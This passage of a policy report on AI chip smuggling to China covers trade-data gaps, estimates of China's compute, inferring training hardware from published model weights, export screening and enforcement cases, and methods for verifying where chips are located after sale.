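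The direction of the gap makes sense because the exporter has a reason to mislead officials in Malaysia, while the importer has little reason to mislead Chinese customs, since selling restricted American chips is legal inside China. Outlook India reported that in October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers that the sender had allegedly declared as electronic components. If the servers had left the country, Malaysia would not have counted them as servers, but China might have.

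The gap may also have innocent explanations. Importing countries often credit goods to the country that made them, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. If a server is assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China can therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Countries may not count goods that only pass through their ports as exports. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these add only a few per cent and cannot explain a sixfold difference. The gap would be much stronger evidence of smuggling if it opened after the United States restricted the chips and did not also appear for goods that nobody has a reason to smuggle.

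The usual customs codes also cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*. To convert the $3.2 billion gap into compute, an analyst therefore has to assume what the shipments contained. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same prices and mix, $3.2 billion would buy about 102,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. It should not be added to that median, because the model probably already covers these chips.

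Individual shipment records give a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), the research group behind *Covert Compute*, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in all, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The gap in the Malaysian figures is over 200 times as large. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the available records mention explicitly. An enforcement agency may still find the 50 shipments more useful than a gap in national statistics, because each shipment has a sender, a date and a receiver.

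The same kind of comparison works for a company. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. Some of them may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, so the model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

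All these comparisons fail if both records are wrong in the same way, so matching records are weak evidence that nothing was smuggled.

### Adding up a national total

ChinaTalk estimated China's compute in two ways and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents both times. To estimate supply, Zakaria added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and compute rented abroad. His 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

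Legal purchases are the best-documented part, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Zakaria puts them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. That includes nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000. The unit doesn't account for the H20's fast memory, so it understates how useful these chips are for running trained models. Most of the 2.8 million comes from domestic production and rented compute. Zakaria considers rented compute and smuggling the two largest sources of uncertainty.

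His colleague Nick Corvino started from demand, in ChinaTalk's companion article. He estimated how much work China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance systems do, and concluded that it would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number to 431,000. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, increased them by half because he suspects under-reporting, and scaled up to the whole industry. That added 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Finally he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, and divided by 0.2:

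558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Corvino is frank that the 20% comes from conversations and from the range others have proposed, and that the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of all chips in use | Implied national total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips in use at a given moment, the calculation should divide the number of chips running at that moment by 0.2, but the 558,000 it uses already includes idle chips. Corvino estimates that 237,000 chips are serving users, and his 298 million chip-hours of training a year average out to another 34,000 chips running around the clock. Dividing the combined 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million chips, half the published total.

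The match between the two ChinaTalk estimates is therefore weaker support than it looks. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, so neither adjusted an estimate to fit the other's. But one of the estimates can range from 1.4 million to 5.6 million under reasonable assumptions, so it would have matched almost any supply count. The totals also differ slightly in scope, since Zakaria includes chips abroad and Corvino describes his total as China's own stock.

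Lists of known data centres give a minimum estimate of computing power. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated data on verified Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned expansion because too little is known. Customs and production data can be used to estimate a country's share of the world total. Epoch AI calculates that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's figure implies that China's share is about an eighth of the world's compute, but it includes rented chips in other countries.

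Estimating a national total also means treating a chip's rated speed as a fair measure of what it can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute by rated speed, but cautions that this may not reflect performance in practice. If Chinese chips lose more time to memory delays or software failures than Nvidia's do, China can have a larger rated total and still train fewer models.

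Dividing the national total among developers is even harder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI chips, but most leading developers train and run their models on chips they don't own. A developer can therefore be one of the country's largest chip users and barely appear in a list of owners.

### Traces of hardware in published weights

Few developers disclose their training hardware, as Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. In a study published in November 2026, Will DePue tries to infer the hardware from the models themselves. DePue is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit research group Unemployment Labs.

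Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from one starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. To save time, the chip splits the job among many parallel workers, and their number depends on how many processing units the chip has. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40, the same numbers go into positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who can recover the seed and the spacing can work out the chip's layout.

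Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 of these processing units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Among the newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The United States has not allowed Blackwell chips to be sold to China.

Training changes most, but not all, of the starting values of a model's weights. A model holds a row of numbers for each symbol it can read, and the rows for symbols that never came up in training can stay unchanged. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. Related research makes this plausible. *SeedPrints* uses the biases that random starting values create to identify models, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that such biases last through extensive training. However, both works identify a model's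 starting values, not the chip that produced them.

DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. Some would fit by luck, so he tested the best candidates on weights he had kept out of the search. He calculated that the best lucky match would be about 8 standard deviations from chance. The strongest results for his six main models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, he also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. This is probably the most persuasive test for readers who cannot follow the statistics, because a single clear mismatch would have cast doubt on the rest.

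The six models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all match Blackwell layouts. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DePue ran ordinary software with the recovered seed on a physical B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. An H100 reproduced none of them, but it did reproduce the surviving rows of the older DeepSeek-V3. When the seed was changed by one, the rows no longer matched.

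DePue confirmed on a real AMD MI300X that the chip can produce the same layouts if its owner switches off half or more of its processing units. He could rule this out for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the two differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not rule out AMD for the other five models, but he thinks it unlikely because someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in this unusual way.

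Most headlines about the method overstate what it shows. DePue's group acknowledged that the traces cannot show where the chips were, how the developers came to use them or whether anyone broke a rule, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The traces also don't show who owned the chips. A developer could have rented them in another country, which may have been lawful at the time. It could also have set a model's starting values on one kind of chip and trained it on another. A later model can also inherit traces from an earlier one. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from Kimi K3, so the six models don't necessarily represent six training runs.

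The method is less useful to an export-control agency for older chips. Nvidia's H100, H800 and H200 share the same Hopper layout, but the company could lawfully sell the H800 to China until late 2023 and never had general permission to sell the H100 there. A match to Hopper therefore doesn't show whether the chips were bought legally or smuggled.

A missing trace proves little. The method needs open weights, and DePue found no such trace in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Before V4 came out, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical signs of American chips, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. V4 still contained traces. Now that the method is public, developers with something to hide have a reason to look for such traces, so the method will probably work best on models released before November 2026.

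Other developers' results make the finding more credible. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still match Hopper chips, so the method does not give a Blackwell result for every model. Soha also reports that, by mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. A government that wanted to rely on the result could repeat the tests fairly cheaply, since the older models' weights are public and the chips can be rented.

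Investigators need a different kind of record to establish where a chip is. Bloomberg traced one Blackwell machine to a Shanghai data centre through a serial number in loan documents, as Thomas describes in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*.

### Calculating how many chips a model needed

Knowing the type of chip makes it possible to estimate the number:

chips needed = training operations / (peak rate × utilisation × time)

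Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful training arithmetic. It differs from the share of a country's chips that are switched on, and analysts who use one figure in place of the other will get badly wrong estimates.

The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a fragment of text the model learns from. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 21 trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10^24 operations.

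Suppose a developer trained such a model on B200s. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so its peak at 16 bits is 36,000 / 16 = 2,250 trillion, or 2.25 × 10^15, operations a second. If the run took 75 days, which is 6.48 million seconds, at 35% utilisation, then

5 × 10^24 / (2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 6.48 × 10^6) ≈ 980 chips

An outsider usually knows neither the utilisation nor the length of the run, and the answer moves a good deal with both:

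| Length of run | 20% utilisation | 35% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 2,858 | 1,633 | 1,143 |
| 75 days | 1,715 | 980 | 686 |
| 150 days | 857 | 490 | 343 |

The highest number is more than eight times the lowest. Arithmetic precision also matters. If the developer did most of the work at 8 bits, the peak rate doubles, so the number of chips halves at the same utilisation.

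DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the 35% utilisation figure. DeepSeek stated that the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 2.788 million chip-hours it disclosed could have supplied about 9.9 × 10^24 operations at the H800's 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 33%. If Corvino is right that the real number of hours was 50% higher, utilisation was about 22%. Chip-hours alone don't determine how many chips were used, since 1,000 chips running for 116 days and 5,000 running for 23 days both come to about 2.8 million chip-hours.

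DePue used the same approach for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. He estimated that training used 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, assuming 35% utilisation and that the chips which set the starting values also did the training. His wider range is 250 to 4,500 chips. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, he estimated thousands of chips for two to three months. According to The Vanguard, his group is not confident in these counts because they depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the weights.

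The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was using several thousand Blackwell chips, while Kasanmascheff attributes a figure of about 2,000 to The Information. These figures count the chips DeepSeek supposedly had, while DePue's count the chips one final training run required. A company normally needs more chips than that because it also runs experiments, restarts failed runs and serves its existing models, so all these figures could be roughly right.

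The formula is more reliable for testing a developer's claim than for estimating its total compute. Suppose a developer reports that its only compute is 150 B200s and that it trained the model in the example in 75 days. Even at the 8-bit peak rate, its chips would have had to run at 114% of their rated speed. An outsider can therefore conclude, without guessing the utilisation, that the developer had more compute than it reported or that the training took longer.

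## Screening buyers and tracing shipments

Outsiders can usually show that a developer has undeclared compute only when it is too late to stop the sale. The seller can act earlier, by holding the chips until the buyer answers its questions. US export rules leave most of this screening to sellers, so its effectiveness depends largely on what each seller can see and is legally expected to ask.

### What each seller has to know

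Some customers buy AI chips directly from the designer or a server maker, and others buy from a reseller. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a few large distributors mostly supply resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. The company that sells to the end customer may therefore be the one with the fewest compliance staff.

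Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what a reseller does with the chips only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. US export rules apply to the chips wherever they are, so a foreign reseller that sends a controlled chip to China without the required licence breaks US law even if it has no office in the United States. BIS can fine the reseller, but a criminal trial requires an indictment and usually an extradition.

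"Knowledge" covers more than certainty, so a seller that notices a red flag has to follow it up. Under BIS guidance, the seller asks about the end use, the end user and the destination, then reviews everything it knows. If the answers explain the red flag, it can ship. If they don't, it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, usually in a licence application, and wait.

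BIS expanded the list in the guidance from 19 red flags in November 2024 to 29 by September 2025. The older ones could apply to almost any product, such as a customer who declines routine installation or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Some of the newer ones concern companies that reappear under another name. For example, a new customer may share senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or may want an item that the seller designed for a company BIS has since listed. BIS published further red flags for diverted AI chips in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence*. Since November 2026, a foreign data centre's failure to provide enough information about how it checks its own customers has also been a red flag, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote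 Access to Advanced Computing*.

Suppose a reseller based in a country where the chips need no licence wants to buy 64 servers with eight H200s each. The reseller is four months old, offers to pay the roughly $19 million in cash, declines installation and wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder's warehouse. Each of these facts matches a red flag on the list, so the seller has to ask who will run the servers and where. If the reseller names a data centre, the seller can ask the data centre to confirm the order and show that it can supply the roughly 650 kilowatts the servers need. If the reseller says its customer's name is confidential, the red flags remain, and a seller that ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

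### Four checks on a sale

Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for sales that BIS defines as high-risk. They rate a check "medium" if it gives real assurance but a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and "low" if a moderately resourced buyer could defeat it alone. They base the ratings on their own judgement, not empirical tests, and assess costs but do not quantify them.

| Check | Main cost | What it catches | Rating | How failure shows |
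|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the buyer is | Staff time or screening software | Buyers on a US list, shells with no history | Medium, combined with ownership | An approved buyer shares an address or director with a listed company |
| Who owns it | Searches of foreign company registers | Hidden parent companies | Medium, combined with identity | Later filings contradict the ownership the buyer declared |
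| Whether the order fits its business | Auditors with local expertise | Orders far beyond the buyer's needs | Low | The declared site never uses the power the chips would need |
| Whether the papers match | Collecting and comparing records for a sample of chips | Missing or misdescribed chips in direct sales | Low | A chip's serial number turns up somewhere else |

To check identity, the seller collects the buyer's registration number, address, directors and main shareholders, along with the intended use and the site where the chips will run. It then compares the names with the Entity List and several other US lists. This check is fairly cheap, but a company with a new name will pass it. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, counted 374 companies in WireScreen's collection of Chinese military and government procurement records, including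 shell companies and commercial intermediaries. BIS would struggle to keep a list of names current for a network that large.

Ownership searches can find links that a list of names misses. Exporters can buy software that searches company filings, but it may miss a well-hidden owner if its data are incomplete or old. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS may eventually have to accredit these products. WireScreen, one of the suppliers they mention, also publishes research showing why exporters need such software. This commercial interest doesn't make its records wrong, but before relying on any product, an exporter could test it on a dozen front companies that investigators have already exposed.

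The seller or an auditor checks whether an order fits the buyer's business by comparing the declared use with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. An unusually large order from a small biology laboratory would stand out. A front company that calls itself a cloud provider is much harder to catch, because almost any number of chips fits that business. The check could exempt orders below a set size to spare small customers, but then a buyer could avoid it by placing several small orders with different sellers.

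Tracing shipments through their paperwork starts with a random sample of chips. An auditor, the exporter or BIS first checks that the licence, electronic export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement list the same parties, quantities and destination. These details must then match the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's log.

Suppose 5% of the chips in a large batch have gone missing and the auditor samples 60. The chance of picking at least one missing chip is

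1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If 5% of the chips in a batch are missing and forged papers hide nine out of ten of those, only 0.5% of the batch has papers that look wrong. The chance of finding one in a sample of 60 is then 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. A clean sample is good evidence only if the records come from companies that would not have helped with a forgery, such as large carriers.

Avellar and Grunewald would limit tracing to direct chip sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Following chips through later sales would require records from foreign companies, and probably cooperation agreements with their governments.

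### The Affiliates Rule

A subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not automatically subject to the parent's restrictions. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS (2025) published on 30 September 2025, would change that for foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. It would also cover companies half owned by certain other restricted parties, including those on the military end-user list. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains how BIS adds up ownership, which gives these results:

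| Company's owners | Would the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Two Entity List companies, with 30% and 20% | Yes, because their stakes add up to 50% |
| A foreign company with 50%, itself half owned by an Entity List company | Yes, although the listed company's indirect share is only 25% |
| An Entity List company with 49% and the right to appoint the board | No, because the rule counts ownership and not control |
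| An Entity List company with 100% of an American subsidiary | No, because the rule covers only foreign companies |

The last row describes a real company, Aivres, a California server maker. It is a subsidiary of China's Inspur Group, which has been on the Entity List since 2023. According to a New York Times investigation reported by Asia Times, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. That may have been lawful if the customers used the servers remotely, since BIS did not restrict such rentals until November 2026. Aivres is not on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule would not cover it.

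The rule is stricter than the knowledge standard. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* describes it as strict liability, so not knowing who owned a customer may reduce an exporter's penalty but is not a complete defence. Exporters would have to check who owns many of their customers to find the few that the rule covers. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would avoid only about 245 licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters, so most of the burden probably comes from these checks.

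BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect, and later extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule then returns unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the US trade truce with China, under which China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports in return. Another extension is quite possible, and exporters have to decide how much to spend preparing for a rule that the US may give up in trade negotiations.

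Lawyers also disagree about what applies during the suspension. The rule added a 29th red flag, which requires a seller that knows of a listed owner to find out the size of that owner's stake. Crowell & Moring says this duty continues. But BIS says in its note on the red flag that it stayed the paragraph until 9 November 2026, and the extension amends the same part of the regulations, so the duty is probably suspended too. A seller that already knows of a listed owner should ask about the stake anyway, because the other red flags still apply.

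The rule would add less than it seems to for the most advanced chips, because BIS already requires a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, whether or not the parent is on a list. It would matter more for ordinary servers, networking equipment and parts. If listed owners start reducing their stakes to just under 50%, that would suggest the threshold is failing.

### What prosecutors allege

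The largest case so far is against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment in March 2026. Agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ting-Wei Sun, while Ruei-Tsang Chang remained a fugitive. According to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026), prosecutors allege that the men sold servers to an unnamed Southeast Asian company and arranged to have them sent on to customers in China. The sales came to about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025.

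The men allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance team. Someone allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers so that the equipment would pass a Commerce Department inspection, CFO Dive reports. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

If the allegations are true, the usual checks were unlikely to work. They assume that the customer may be lying and that the seller wants to find out, but here prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the seller. Serial numbers can be forged and false documents can agree with one another, but electricity use would have been harder to fake. At the price and power use in the reseller example above, servers worth $2.5 billion would need roughly 85 megawatts, and a power company could have said whether the buyer's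 sites used close to that much.

In a smaller case in Florida, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a fake property company in Tampa as a front and that 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Law enforcement stopped two other alleged attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s, which the government wants to keep. This cover story is less convincing than the previous one, because a property company that orders hundreds of data-centre chips resembles the bakery that orders lasers. But if the company bought the chips inside the United States, the seller may not have thought of the order as an export.

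In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using papers that misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them. Checking the papers against the contents of the boxes could have exposed the false descriptions, but comparing the papers only with each other might not have.

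### What contracts and trade records show

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) starts with the buyers, whereas indictments describe sellers that investigators already suspected. It examined Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a state telecoms research institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

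C4ADS concludes that the institutions used their academic status to justify imports and obscure ties to military and intelligence bodies. Its published examples only partly support this. It describes Peking University's ties to the defence industry as indirect, and its entry for Shanghai Maritime University is a tender that had not yet been awarded. The evidence that universities can get the chips is stronger than the evidence about who else uses them.

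American exporters probably had no chance to screen these universities. The last seller was a Chinese company, and the contracts don't show how many others had owned the chips before it.

C4ADS used trade data to trace 50 diverted shipments at an earlier stage, as they moved through Southeast Asia and India to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They averaged about $268,000 each. At the average price in the university contracts, about $30,000 a chip, a shipment of that value would have held about nine chips, or roughly one server. If BIS required extra checks only for large orders, it would miss many shipments of this size unless it added up each buyer's purchases over a year.

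The third route that C4ADS describes is layered ownership. Its main example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Sellers often can establish only a possible tie from an ownership search, and the 50% test provides no guidance for cases where they can't identify the owners.

### Paying private auditors to check exporters

Avellar and Grunewald consider BIS's budget small and its technology outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a shortfall. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking, though no such system exists yet.

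Under the proposal, an exporter would upload an auditor's report on each customer that buys more than a set number of chips. BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records and identify customers with no report. Without this comparison, an exporter could avoid scrutiny by leaving out its most suspicious customers. BIS officers would then read the high-risk reports.

An auditor paid by the exporter has a reason to overlook violations. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this problem is serious but can be reduced. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers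 assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Export auditors have a harder job because they can't measure a customer's honesty the way they could measure pollution, but the same changes would remove much of their reason to please the exporter.

Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year from an exporter and expects to keep the contract for five years. An honest report that loses the client costs the auditor $1.5 million. If getting caught in a false report would cost it an accreditation worth $10 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of getting caught is above 15%. BIS would have to repeat more than 15% of the audits, even if every repeat audit of a false report exposed it. If BIS assigned the auditors and paid them from a fund that all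 exporters supported, an auditor would lose little by offending any one exporter, and repeating 5% of the audits might be enough. Exporters would pay about the same but could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

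## Verifying where chips are after they are sold

Checks on a buyer and its paperwork end when the chips arrive, and the buyer can then move them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The table compares six ways to find out. Its ratings come from Avellar and Grunewald, who did not rate satellite positioning.

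| Method | Main cost | Access it needs | What a good result shows | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Trained staff and travel for every visit | Inspectors enter the data centre | The sampled chips were there that day | High |
| Fixed cameras | Installation | Permanent cameras in the server rooms | The visible equipment has stayed in place | Medium |
| Directed video tour | Staff time on both sides | Auditors see inside by video | The sampled chips were there during the call | Medium |
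| Random return requests | Shipping, spare chips and secure storage | The owner gives up a few chips for some days | The sampled chips were near enough to arrive on time | High |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and an antenna | Location data only | Where the device reports that it is | – |
| Ping-based location verification | Software and a network of servers | Location data only | The chip was within a certain distance of a server | High |

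### Inspections and cameras

Before an on-site inspection, the data centre sends the inspectors its export licence, a plan of its racks and the serial numbers of its chips. The inspectors then look for a random sample of those chips. This works best if they have an independent list of the chips that should be there, which BIS mostly lacks. Its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received in total, but the company may have sold some since. Only data centres approved under one BIS programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Even without a list, if a company has bought 10,000 chips and its building has room for 2,000, inspectors can tell that the chips aren't all there.

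Inspectors cannot rely on serial number labels alone, as the replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that the equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the company's representatives against names it submitted in advance. They would reserve these visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper check has found something odd.

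Fixed cameras have a precedent in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq had remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would sign its footage with its own cryptographic key and be in view of at least one other camera. A directed tour, which needs no installation, has an employee walk through the building with a camera while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Both methods work only if the auditor can recognise AI-generated video, which is the main reason they are rated lower.

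In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Chip inspections could fail in the same way, because inspectors who find every chip at a declared data centre still don't know whether the company has others it never declared.

### Random returns and chip registries

BIS or an auditor can also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there confirm that each chip is genuine and send it back. A chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country when the request went out. A late or missing chip prompts an inspection, though the owner may only have lost track of it.

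As with a sample of shipping papers, if a share d of the chips is missing, the chance that n requests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If 10% of chips are missing, 29 requests for randomly chosen chips give about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, reaching the same chance takes about 299 requests. In general, it takes about 3/d requests, where d is the fraction missing, almost regardless of how many chips there are. If all 299 chips are accounted for, BIS can be fairly confident that less than 1% are missing. In a country with 200,000 chips, that could still mean almost 2,000 missing chips.

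Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centres already replace chips that fail. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. This holds for a whole country, where 299 requests among 200,000 chips is 0.15%, a third of the ordinary rate. But a company with 5,000 chips replaces only about 22 a year, so 299 requests would be more than thirteen times its usual workload. BIS could test one such company for large losses without overburdening it, but to detect small losses it would have to sample across many companies. BIS could also lend owners spare chips while theirs are away.

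Random returns need a chip registry, a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. No such registry exists for AI chips, but phones have something similar. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how mobile networks check a phone's identity number against a list of stolen phones before letting it connect. A chip registry would also expose contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same chip. It would be weakest at tracking chips resold abroad, because BIS would need foreign companies, and probably their governments, to report each new owner.

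### Why satellite positioning and internet addresses are not enough

Satellite positioning can be accurate to within a few metres, but its signals are often weak inside a data centre, and the device has to report its own position. IAPS found that an owner can falsify that report cheaply, so the method suits companies that fear getting caught but is a poor check on those with a strong reason to cheat.

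Internet addresses are similarly weak evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at addresses that databases place in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that the traffic may only have passed through China while the chips were elsewhere. The finding could give investigators a lead, but it would not prove a violation.

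### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. This delay depends on how far the signal has to travel, so the chip doesn't have to report its own location.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, stored so that the owner cannot easily read or copy it.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
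3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signed reply back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows which chip answered. Because the number was new, the chip cannot have prepared the reply earlier.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

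greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away.

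A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server. It might be in Shenzhen, or in a data centre next door with a congested connection. A second server can narrow down the location. If the same chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of that city.

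Location is harder to verify near a restricted country's border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.5 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply, to show that it is outside China. According to IAPS, a rough distance is often enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country, but to find a chip that could be anywhere, BIS would need many more servers, and the result might be off by 10 to 1,000 km.

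A capable adversary can falsify the timing, so a good reply is strong evidence of a chip's location but not proof. IAPS expects a registry to make large-scale falsification impractical for almost anyone except a state.

### What silence means

A smuggled chip will probably not respond to location checks, so BIS would spend much of its time on unresponsive chips. Suppose a country has 10,000 registered chips, of which 100 have been smuggled out. On a given day, 2% of the other 9,900 don't respond because they are switched off, broken or disconnected. BIS then has about 298 unresponsive chips, only a third of which are smuggled. If it waits a month, and only 0.2% of the chips that weren't smuggled remain unresponsive throughout, the list shrinks to about 120, of which five in six are smuggled. Waiting makes the list far more useful, but it also gives smugglers another month before BIS investigates.

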